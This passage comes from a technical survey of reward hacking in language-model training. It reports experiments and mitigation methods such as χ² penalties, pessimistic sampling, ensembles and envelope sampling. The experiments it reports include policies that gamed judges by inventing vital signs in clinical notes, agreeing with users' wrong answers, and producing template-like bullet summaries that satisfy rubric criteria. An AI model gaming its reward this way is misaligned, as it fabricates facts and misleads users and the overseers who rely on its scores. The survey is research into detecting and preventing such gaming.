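| Agreeing on a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Settling five issues in a project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Planning ahead made little difference when the negotiators bargained only over price. It helped more when they could trade concessions on several issues, and the trained assistants learned to reveal their own priorities less often. In the camping task, another multi-turn method did better, at 0.54.

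Repeated data collection matters for coverage because the newly deployed policy produces the data after each round, so the product of ratios starts again from 1. Jiang and colleagues warn that repeated improvement on the same data would quickly push the policy towards responses the data do not cover. However, their experiments used the same model as the negotiating partner throughout, so they do not test what happens when the users change.

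*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang et al., September 2026) trains an assistant on complete simulated dialogues instead. The assistant pursues a private goal, such as getting a friend to play a board game faster, while trying not to damage the relationship. It cannot see the other speaker's goal. A reward model scores every message on six qualities, including progress towards the goal and attention to the relationship. It writes a few yes-or-no criteria for each quality and counts how many the message meets. The reward gives more weight to building rapport early in the dialogue and to reaching the goal later, and the last message also receives a reward for the final outcome.

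Across four benchmarks and four small language models, this raised goal achievement by an average of 9.2 percentage points. With the same rewards, the optimiser PPO beat a multi-turn version of GRPO, another popular method, by 9.9 points. GRPO compares each result with the average of a group, while PPO trains a second network to predict how well the conversation will go from each history. A single group average is a poor standard for dialogue because the third turn may come just before an agreement in one conversation and during a quarrel in another.

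Scoring every message gives the policy more guidance, but errors in the scores can also add up. The message scores have a weight of 0.3 in the final reward, so if they are 0.1 too high at each of 15 turns, the total is 0.45 too high before discounting. Wang and colleagues compared their automatic scores with human ratings of 100 dialogues and found a correlation of 0.82 for individual messages and at least 0.93 for the two outcome measures. This is good evidence that the scores are right on average, but a type of failure that affects one dialogue in 100 would be absent from such a sample 37% of the time.

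## What experiments with language models show

If the argument about rare responses is right, hard optimisation can lower the true reward by favouring responses that are rare in the data and that the reward model overrates. Experiments often confirm that the true reward falls, but a reward model that gives too many points for length would also cause a fall, even though long answers are common in any test set. To support the argument about rare responses, an experiment has to show which responses lowered the true reward and how often the model wrote them before training.

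### The true reward rises and then falls

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges. It labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the large model's score, which served as the true reward.

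The true reward first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, and count the true reward from that policy's level. Two curves fitted the results:

- best-of-N: true reward = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b are fitted to the results and depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. For best-of-N, the curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the curve returns to its starting level when the divergence is e² ≈ 7.4 times its value at the peak.

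The divergence of best-of-N is about log N − (N − 1)/N, so it grows very slowly with N. If the gain peaked at 1,000 draws (5.9 nats), best-of-N would need about 50 billion draws to lose all of it. That is far more than anyone has tested, but Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

The true reward was higher and declined less when the reward model was larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a Kullback–Leibler penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

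They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and the amount of training data. Test loss may therefore be a useful guide to robustness within one experimental set-up.

Could ordinary random error explain the decline? Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Among responses with a given learned reward, the average true reward is then

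learned reward × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in learned reward is a gain in true reward, so the true reward never falls. Since the true reward measured in the experiment did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors have a different distribution or some other factor is involved. Large errors on a few rare responses could explain the fall, as could a learned reward that consistently favors some common feature. The experiment therefore shows that reward hacking occurs but doesn't identify its cause.

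The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true reward. The reinforcement learning curve above fitted these verdicts with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well. Smaller models, and models kept close to the reference policy, relied more on simple features such as length. Every response has a length, so this kind of failure can occur without rare responses.

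### More comparisons help slowly

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with current models and asked how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their theory treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a share p of all responses is suitable for a given prompt, then

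gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of KL and log(1 + 2pM))

The size of the action space sets the limit on the data side. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons contain no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than pick the best suitable response among those 2M. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log n) above the average, so the limit rises slowly as comparisons are added. With p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 24%.

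A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true reward, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from its preferences. The researchers used 1,000 prompts with 600 responses each. A curve of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation in the gain for both best-of-N and the exponential tilt.

This is good evidence about how much optimisation can achieve with a given dataset. It is weaker evidence about what goes wrong afterwards, because the theory does not include any especially harmful responses. Real reward models also generalise from one response to another, which the theory assumes they cannot do, so the good fit does not confirm the theory's explanation of why the gain grows slowly.

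### Best-of-N on school mathematics

For math problems, an answer key can provide the true reward. Huang and colleagues, whose best-of-N theorems appear in earlier sections, also tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They sampled about 20,000 answers to each question from several small language models and used four reward models to select from random subsets of N answers.

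With the weakest reward model, accuracy first rose and then fell as N grew, while the learned reward of the chosen answers kept rising. The table shows the change in accuracy at N = 8,192 as a percentage of each language model's own accuracy.

| Language model | OpenAssistant reward model (1.4B) | Gemma-based (2B) | Llama-based (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
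| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |

Random scores would leave accuracy unchanged, so the negative figures in the first column mean that the highest-scoring answers were wrong more often than the average answer. These answers are rare, since best-of-8,192 returns roughly the top 0.01% by score. The early rise in accuracy shows that the weak reward model was still helpful at moderately high scores and became misleading only near the top, which is the pattern the argument about rare responses depends on.

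The experiment is missing two parts of the argument. It does not show that the weak reward model had a low test error, and wrong answers in general are not rare for these language models. The top answers may have shared a feature that the reward model scored highly.

Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of all of Gemma-2-2B's answers to one question, separately for right and wrong answers. With ArmoRM, the best of the reward models, the top right answer scored higher than every wrong one, so best-of-N would always find a right answer to that question with enough draws. The other reward models separated right from wrong less well. This is the right kind of evidence because it shows the top scores directly, but it covers only one question and one language model.

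The decline also depended on the task. On MATH, a collection of harder problems, the weak reward model lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 20%. Phi-3-Mini's accuracy rose by 3%, which is within the margin of error.

### Accuracy among the best responses

If errors in scoring the top answers cause most of the harm, as the earlier calculation by Zhang and colleagues indicates, fixing them should help more than fixing errors elsewhere. The same researchers tested this with rubrics, which are weighted lists of yes-or-no criteria for judging the answers to a prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked answers against them during training.

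The researchers improved the rubrics by showing GPT-4.1 two answers to the same prompt and asking it for criteria that would tell them apart. Some pairs came from a good model and others from an excellent one. The researchers then measured how often each kind of rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's own preferences, separately for pairs of strong answers from Qwen3-8B and pairs of weaker answers from Qwen3-8B-Base. Finally, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each kind of rubric and counted how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model to Qwen3-8B.

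| Rubric | Agreement, strong answers | Agreement, weaker answers | Wins, general | Wins, health | Wins, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Improved with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Improved with one excellent pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Improved with four excellent pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
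| The same, with more varied answers | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. The good pair made the rubric more accurate on weaker answers, while the excellent pair made it more accurate on strong ones and led to the better policy in all three subjects. The last two rows fit this pattern less well, because more varied answers produced better policies even though agreement on strong answers was slightly lower.

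In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained with the original rubrics, or with rubrics improved using a single pair, peaked early and then quickly got worse. Policies trained with rubrics improved using several varied pairs declined much later.

These results support the claim that accuracy among high-scoring responses matters most. They are weaker evidence about harmful responses, because many of the errors were failures to separate an excellent answer from a very good one. The agreement figures count every tie as an error, so 40.3% does not mean that the rubric usually scored the worse answer higher. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the policies, which may make the method look better than it is. However, the improved rubrics also raised scores on two benchmarks that use criteria from human experts, from 0.300 to 0.351 in health and from 0.269 to 0.302 in finance.

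### Invented vital signs in clinical notes

The closest match to the argument about rare responses is an experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues, who also analysed the stylised example with one good response and many bad ones. A language model with 4 billion parameters wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. A second model, the judge, scored each note for completeness on nine items, including whether the note recorded vital signs such as blood pressure and pulse.

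This judge overrated notes that contained invented numbers. In one transcript, the doctor says only that the vital signs look completely normal, but the resulting note lists a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other values that nobody mentioned. The judge gave the note full marks. GPT-5.6 Terra, a much stronger model that supplied the true reward in place of physicians, gave it 0.5 out of 1 and counted six invented values.

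Before any training, 1.6% of the notes contained three or more invented vital signs. To try to correct the judge, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra assess eight notes, and another model rewrote the judge's scoring instructions wherever Terra and the judge disagreed. In one version, the eight notes were ordinary samples from the original model. In the other, they came from a sampling scheme that favours rare outputs, which the next section explains. They then trained the note-writing model against each corrected judge, three times per version.

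| Training updates | Notes with three or more invented vital signs, judge corrected on ordinary samples | The same, judge corrected on samples aimed at rare outputs | Quality, ordinary samples | Quality, samples aimed at rare outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| 64 | 15.1% | 2.1% | 0.589 | 0.666 |
| 128 | 19.8% | 1.0% | 0.563 | 0.658 |

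When the judge was corrected on ordinary samples, the original judge's completeness score rose from 0.83 to 0.875 while the quality of the notes fell. Anyone looking only at that score would have thought training was going well.

The training method can make a rare kind of note common. The researchers collected 16 notes by the original model for each of 16 transcripts, 256 in all. For each transcript, the corrected judge ranked the notes, and the model learned to prefer the two highest-ranked notes to the two lowest-ranked. At a rate of 1.6%, about four of the 256 notes would contain three or more invented vital signs. But if the judge ranks such notes near the top, they are much more likely than others to be among those the model learns to prefer.

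A sample of eight ordinary notes would include one with this many invented values only about 12% of the time. This is only part of the explanation, because the ordinary samples did reveal some made-up facts. All the rewritten instructions required the judge to penalise unsupported claims, but those based on ordinary samples only capped or reduced the score for invented vital signs, while those based on rare outputs set it to zero. The labels from ordinary samples therefore led to a penalty that was too weak, and training exploited the remaining error.

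The starting rate of 1.6% is one note out of 64, and the final rate of 1.0% is two out of 192. These counts are too small to show that the second version improved on the original model in this respect. The 95% interval for the 19.8% is wide, from 4.7% to 42.2%, mainly because one of the three training runs was much worse than the others. The difference between the two versions at 128 updates is clearer, with an interval from 4.7 to 40.6 percentage points.

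An earlier version of the experiment used older models and 1,600 notes per condition, but only one training run for each. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 0.8% to 22.1% with the uncorrected judge, and to 17.4% when the judge was corrected on ordinary samples. It was 0.2% when the judge was corrected on samples aimed at rare outputs. However, 72% of the original model's notes already contained some substantial fabrication, and training against the uncorrected judge raised this to 90%.

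Neither version shows that the judge started with a low test error. Before training, the judge gave the notes an average of 0.83 for completeness, while GPT-5.6 Terra gave them 0.65 for quality. The scales are different, but the scores do not suggest that the judge was rarely wrong. The absence of physicians matters less for the vital signs, which a reader can check against the transcript, than for the overall quality scores.

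### Agreeing with a mistaken user

The second experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues is simpler and more artificial. A user asks a trivia question and suggests a wrong answer. The language model can choose only between the correct answer and the user's. It also receives a short text with the relevant facts, so it is wrong 3.1% of the time. The judge is instructed to reward agreement with the user.

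The researchers calculated the exact exponential tilt from the model's probability for each answer and the judge's scores, without training the model.

| β | Wrong answers, larger judge | Wrong answers, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 37.7% | 45.0% |
| 8 | 89.5% | 92.0% |

The formula for the odds given earlier, p/(1 − p) × exp(βΔ), nearly reproduces these figures. With p = 0.031 and an advantage of Δ = 0.73 for the wrong answer, the probability of the wrong answer is 37% at β = 4. The experiment measures how often the model is wrong and how much the judge prefers the wrong answer, and the other figures follow approximately from the formula. It shows that a real language model and a real judge can have values for which the tilt is harmful, but not that training would produce that tilt.

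The test confirms the earlier calculation about labels. It used 58 questions with 116 answers to label, and each label corrected one answer. The original model nearly always produced correct answers, and after 256 samples from it the error at β = 4 was still 33%. Collecting all 116 labels by sampling from this model took more than 14,000 draws on average, compared with 450 for the sampling scheme that favours rare outputs. The ratio is about 32, close to the 1/0.031 that the coupon collector's argument predicts.

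The experiment's design limits what it can show about undetected failures. The researchers deliberately caused the judge's error by telling it to prefer agreement. The failure rate of 3.1% is also high enough for an ordinary test to catch. A random sample of 100 answers would contain about three wrong ones, and someone who looked at the judge's scores for those three would notice the problem.

### Judges that follow a list of criteria

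Recent experiments with rubrics show the same rise and fall as in 2022. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both this judge and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to 1,000 separate health questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. By step 600, the gap between the two scores had grown from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

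A judge that is always too generous by the same amount cannot explain why one score fell while the other rose. The scores alone can't rule out that the stronger judge's errors changed as the answers changed. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined the answers, which had become more uniform and template-like, and the criteria that the training judge wrongly marked as satisfied.

Their explanation involves shortcuts that work on almost every prompt. Many rubrics contain general criteria, for example that the answer should be well organised. A policy that starts every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy that criterion on every prompt, whatever the summary contains. Such answers need not be rare in the data. The policy only has to find a feature that is easy to produce and that the judge accepts in place of the real quality. Under general criteria, it then earns reward for that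 feature thousands of times. This experiment is therefore evidence of reward hacking in general.

A rubric can fail even when the judge applies it correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues also found that the training judge and a stronger judge diverged. According to Yang and colleagues, Mahmoud's group attributes this both to failures of the training judge and to limitations of the rubrics.

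A rubric that omits something important has a gap in its specification, which differs from an error on rare responses. Suppose a rubric for the medicine question gives points for naming paracetamol, stating the maximum dose and recommending a pharmacist. An answer could earn all the points and still bury the warning about a double dose under a page of general advice. If the designers define a correct score by the rubric, its error on this answer is zero, and no test against the same rubric will reveal a problem, however many rare responses the test includes.

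## Ways to limit the damage and what each assumes

The coverage coefficient and the reward model's mean squared error determine the single-turn limit on regret. The coefficient grows as the policy moves away from the data. Developers can limit how far the policy moves, lower the scores of responses that the reward model is unsure about, collect labels for the kinds of responses the policy is moving toward, or use a reward that is harder to exploit. Each remedy relies on an assumption that a low test error does not establish.

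### The Kullback–Leibler penalty

If every learned reward lies between −B and B, the exponential tilt can multiply or divide a response's probability by at most exp(2βB). For rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is e^β, which is 7.4 at β = 2, about 22,000 at β = 10 and 485 million at β = 20. A response with a probability of one in a million therefore stays rare at β = 2 whatever its reward, but at β = 20 the limit is too large to keep it rare.

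*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* analyses a loop in which each round compares responses sampled from the current policy. Developers refit the reward model on all the comparisons so far, then form the next policy by tilting the original reference policy towards the new reward. Every kind of response that the reference policy produces keeps at least exp(−2βB) times its original probability, so the comparisons continue to cover it. The fitted reward soon ranks the right response first, so total regret stays below a fixed limit. With a fixed set of n comparisons between responses sampled from the reference policy, expected regret shrinks exponentially in n.

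This regret counts only the response with the highest fitted reward, not what the randomised policy writes while developers collect the feedback. The proof also assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly and that the best response beats every other by a fixed margin. Such a margin is hard to reconcile with an effective 10^43 responses to one history, because the best answer will have paraphrases that are just as good. With B = 1 and β = 5, a response can become 22,000 times rarer, so it may take a very long time to reappear in the comparisons.

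Limiting divergence from the reference policy can fail when the largest errors in the learned reward are big enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential, as 1/t² does. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average learned reward with divergence arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by making extreme scores slightly more common.

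- Scores above 1,000 have a probability of one in a million. Raising it to 1% adds about 20 to the average learned reward, because these scores average 2,000, and costs 0.08 nats of divergence.
- Scores above a million have a probability of 10^−12. Raising it to 1 in 100,000 also adds about 20, but costs only 0.00015 nats.

If the probability of a score above t were e^(−t) instead, raising the share of scores above 1,000 to 1% would require a KL divergence of almost 10 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy hardly changes except on a few responses with enormous errors, so the true reward may not improve at all. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens, if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

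Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 texts by a chat model scores that were roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for token strings with extreme scores and found none that would defeat the penalty. Writing the best string 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about the tails, but Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption is unlikely to hold in practice.

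Keeping the learned reward within fixed limits also prevents this failure, but not the one in the earlier example with one good response and many bad ones. The learned rewards there were only 0 and 0.5, and the tilt at β = 20 still produced a bad response 96% of the time.

All these results describe the exact tilt. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* compared it with real training and best-of-N sampling on summarisation and safety tasks. At every divergence tested, best-of-N gained close to as much learned reward as the tilt would have, while PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimisation gained much less. A policy trained with any of those three methods is therefore some distance from the optimum, and the tilt's limit on probability ratios need not hold for it.

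### Penalising the coverage coefficient itself

The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas the limit on the reward error depends on the average of the ratio itself. An earlier example had a divergence of only 0.15 and a coverage coefficient of about 100,000. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose penalising the second quantity. They use the χ² divergence, which equals (C(π) − 1)/2 if the reference policy supplied the data. For each history, training then maximises

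E[r̂(x, y)] − (1/β) × (C(π) − 1)/2

and the optimal policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × max(0, β(r̂(x, y) − λ(x)))

where λ(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability now grows in proportion to its score above λ, instead of exponentially. For rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio never exceeds 1 + β, which is 11 at β = 10. Responses that score below λ get a probability of zero.

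The next table applies both penalties to the example with many bad responses, which have a total probability of 0.1% under the reference policy.

| β | Bad responses, Kullback–Leibler penalty | Bad responses, χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0.6% |
| 14 | 52% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 96% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 100% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

A Kullback–Leibler penalty with β = 5 would also have kept the share near 1.2%, so the χ² penalty's advantage here is that it leaves much more room for error in choosing β. But because the formula contains only the learned reward, the policy at β = 20 would still have written the rare responses only 1.1% of the time if they had really been better than the common one.

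The χ² penalty also improves the guarantee. The earlier limit on regret contained the coverage coefficients of both the trained policy π̂ and the comparison policy π*. Since π̂ now maximises the penalised reward, its learned reward can fall short of that of π* by at most (C(π*) − C(π̂))/(2β). Adding the two error terms gives

regret ≤ √(C(π*) × MSE) + C(π*)/(2β) + [ √(C(π̂) × MSE) − C(π̂)/(2β) ]

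As the trained policy's coverage C(π̂) grows, the penalty eventually outgrows the error, so the bracket never exceeds β × MSE/2 and the upper bound on regret does not depend on C(π̂). If β = √(C(π*)/MSE), the three terms add up to at most 2√(C(π*) × MSE), which is eight times the lower bound for any method. In the table's example, β is about 21 and the upper bound is about 0.095, while the actual regret is about 0.011.

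In offline reinforcement learning, pessimism means judging a policy by an unfavourable possibility among those consistent with the data. A pessimistic method finds a policy at least nearly as good as any that the data cover well, but it may miss good responses that the data cover poorly.

Huang and colleagues (2024) implement the idea with a small change to direct preference optimisation. They replace the logarithm of the probability ratio in the usual loss with the ratio plus its logarithm. The logarithm is still needed because the pure χ² optimum sets some responses' probabilities to zero, which makes their rewards impossible to recover. With n comparisons, the regret shrinks in proportion to √(C(π*)/n), and they give an example in which no value of β lets ordinary direct preference optimisation do comparably well.

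The theorem assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy and that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. For judges with arbitrary preferences, the paper proves that no method's guarantee can depend only on the coverage of the comparison policy. The best β depends on C(π*), which nobody knows. Setting β without knowing C(π*) makes the bound on regret proportional to C(π*) instead of its square root.

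### Inference-Time Pessimism

The same policy is available without any training. Huang and colleagues, who proved the best-of-N results in earlier sections, call their method Inference-Time Pessimism. For rewards between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them with the reward model.
2. Find the λ for which the average of max(0, β(r̂ − λ)) over these responses is 1. Sorting the scores makes this quick.
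3. Go through a further batch of N responses one at a time, accepting each with probability max(0, r̂ − λ)/(1 − λ).
4. Return the first response accepted. If none is, return one more draw from the reference policy.

Suppose ten draws contain five responses scoring 0.2, four scoring 0.5 and one scoring 0.9. At β = 10, λ is 0.38. The method never accepts a response scoring 0.2, accepts one scoring 0.5 about 19% of the time and accepts one scoring 0.9 about 84% of the time. If later draws have the same mix of scores, it returns a response scoring 0.9 52% of the time and one scoring 0.5 the other 48%. Best-of-10 would always return the response scoring 0.9 from the original ten draws.

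Drawing a million responses instead of ten would leave these shares the same. In best-of-N, N determines both how many good responses the search finds and how far it reaches into the rare ones, where the reward model may be wrong. In Inference-Time Pessimism, β controls that reach, and a larger N only makes the estimate of λ more accurate and an early stop less likely. A response with a one in a million chance will turn up among enough draws, but when N is large, the method returns it at most about 1 + β times in a million, even if its score is perfect.

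The paper's Theorem 4.1 states the guarantee. If N is at least of order β, up to a logarithm, then

regret ≤ a constant × [ √(C(π*) × MSE) + C(π*)/β + β × MSE ]

The first two terms fall or stay the same as β grows, and the third rises. None of them contains N, so the guarantee never gets worse with more computation. Accuracy can still fall as N grows if it started out better than the guarantee, but not below the guarantee. For a coefficient of 100 and a typical error of 0.01, the best β is about 1,000, so the method needs on the order of 1,000 draws. Sampling the exponential tilt this way takes far more draws, since the number grows like e^β.

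In the experiments on school mathematics, best-of-8,192 with the weakest reward model lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini by 5.6%. Inference-Time Pessimism raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. Pessimism gave no advantage with the strongest reward model, where it raised accuracy by 12.4% and best-of-8,192 raised it by 13.1%. Many of the other differences were also too small to be significant. Huang and colleagues suspect that best-of-N does well here because the answers are either right or wrong. They also reported the best β for each case, and finding it requires knowing the correct answers. Developers would have to choose β without such answers for open conversation.

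### Soft best-of-N

A simpler modification of best-of-N picks one of the N responses at random, with probability proportional to exp(β × learned reward). If β is zero, this is the same as sampling from the reference policy. It approaches ordinary best-of-N as β grows, and the exponential tilt as N grows with β fixed.

For rewards between 0 and 1, soft best-of-N makes a response at most N e^β / (e^β + N − 1) times as likely as before. This factor never exceeds the smaller of N and e^β. With 1,000 draws and β = 3, it is about 20, so a bad response that appears once in 1,000 draws reaches the user at most 2% of the time. Under best-of-1,000, the same response could reach the user 63% of the time.

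Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, found in both theory and experiments that the smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor. Their analysis doesn't use the mean squared error. It uses

(1/β) log E[exp(β e²)]

which equals the mean squared error as β approaches zero but gives large errors much more weight otherwise. If a reward model is wrong by 1 on one response in 10,000, its mean squared error is 0.0001, whereas this measure is 0.12 at β = 10. A test that establishes a low average error therefore says little about whether the guarantee of Aminian and colleagues is useful, because the measure depends on the rare large errors that the test is likely to miss.

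### Lowering the score where the reward model is unsure

The methods so far treat a response as risky when the reference policy rarely produces it. Another approach is to try to estimate the reward model's uncertainty directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-N by choosing the response with the highest r̂(x, y) − λα(x, y), where α estimates the uncertainty and λ is now a fixed weight.

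If the penalty λα is always at least as large as the reward model's error, the chosen response's true reward is no lower than its reduced score. That score is at least as high as the best candidate's reduced score, which is at most 2λα below the best candidate's true reward. The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best candidate, however badly the reward model overrates the others. The guarantee fails if a bad response has a large error but a small estimated uncertainty.

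Reward models normally output a single number with no measure of uncertainty. The usual way to estimate that uncertainty is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), by Coste and colleagues, tested such ensembles in the set-up of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which uses a large reward model in place of human judges. Three rules for combining the scores became common: take the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

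Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. If the true reward is uncertain and training uses a Kullback–Leibler penalty, the pessimistic score is

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βr)]

where the average is over the possible rewards of the response. For weak optimisation this is close to the mean, and for very strong optimisation it approaches the lowest score. Cutting the formula off after the second term gives the mean minus β/2 times the variance.

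Suppose three reward models score a response 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The mean is 0.60. The formula gives 0.53 at β = 1, 0.21 at β = 10 and 0.11 at β = 100. The variance rule gives a close 0.54 at β = 1, but at β = 10 it gives −0.03, which is lower than any of the three scores. The variance rule is therefore a good approximation only if the disagreement is small compared with 1/β. A response that all three models score at 0.6 keeps that score under every rule.

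The weakness of ensembles is that reward models can agree and still be wrong. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* considers n reward models trained independently by the same procedure. As n grows, the policy optimised against their mean converges, at a rate of 1/√n, to the policy optimised against the average reward the procedure would produce over infinitely many training runs. This eliminates reward hacking if that average is the true reward, but if the procedure has a systematic bias, adding models brings the policy closer to the biased optimum. The paper uses this result to explain the "herding" that Eisenstein and colleagues described in 2023, where ensembles removed independent errors but kept shared ones. Shared errors are likely when all the models start from the same base model.

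Using models from different developers may not be enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics with a reward averaged over four evaluators: the model itself and frozen models from three other families. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the evaluators' average score kept rising.

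### New labels for each new policy

Developers can also correct the reward model on the kinds of responses the policy has learned to produce. They train a policy, collect comparisons of its responses, retrain the reward model on them and train the policy again. A type of bad response that was too rare to appear in the first dataset may then be common enough for judges to notice.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran this loop for four rounds and compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A separate reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels and served as the true reward. Each round added preferences for 1,000 instructions.

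- Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, ahead of using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from all rounds.
- Averaging the reward models from all rounds was hardly better than using the latest model alone. With the larger reward models, taking the mean or the lowest score came close to pooling the data.
- Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had learned to exploit a reward model.

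After one round, the true reward collapsed once the divergence passed about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gap between learned and true reward shrank with each round, though most methods gained little after the third. Every design still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

The coverage coefficient suggests why the problem shrinks but does not disappear. As shown earlier, adding a policy's own responses to the data limits the coefficient only for that policy, and none of those responses come from the next one. Wolf and colleagues saw a related pattern in the scores, where the distributions of learned and true rewards diverged again once the policy had moved beyond its latest training data.

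Their simulated judge also labelled the policy's new responses as accurately as the old ones. Human judges may be less accurate on new responses, particularly if training has taught the policy to produce errors that people overlook. They would then repeat the mistake in the new labels. The loop is also expensive, since every round needs another batch of labels and another training run.

### Envelope sampling

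Dandapanthula and colleagues look for the best responses to label before the final training run, to make one round of labels more useful. Their method, envelope sampling, starts from the policy π_j obtained by optimising against the uncorrected judge. For each response, it finds the highest probability the response could have under a policy optimised against any reward that differs from the judge's by a limited amount. These probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, form the envelope. Experts label responses drawn from it, developers use the labels to correct the judge, and training starts again from the original policy.

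The reason for this choice is another limit on regret, this time counting the Kullback–Leibler penalty as part of the objective:

regret ≤ (β/2) × (largest probability ratio) × (variance of the corrected judge's error)

The ratio is a response's probability under a policy that training could produce, divided by its probability under the distribution of labelled responses. The variance is taken over the labelled distribution. The envelope makes the largest ratio as small as possible. If a distribution keeps every ratio at or below C, then C times the probability it gives each response is at least the highest probability any of those policies gives that response. Summing over all responses shows that C is at least the sum of those highest probabilities, which is exactly the envelope's largest ratio.

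The reward that raises a response's probability the most is the judge's own score plus a bonus for that response alone, so finding the highest probability doesn't require a search over infinitely many rewards. The permitted rewards are those whose differences from the judge's score have a spread of at most S and a standard deviation under π_j of at most M. A rare response can receive the full bonus S because it barely affects the standard deviation, while a common one can receive only a smaller bonus. With β = 5, S = 1 and M = 0.1, a response with a probability of 50% could rise to 73%, and one with a probability of 0.01% could rise to 1.5%. Envelope sampling therefore makes the ratio of the rare response's probability to the common one's about 100 times what it is under π_j.

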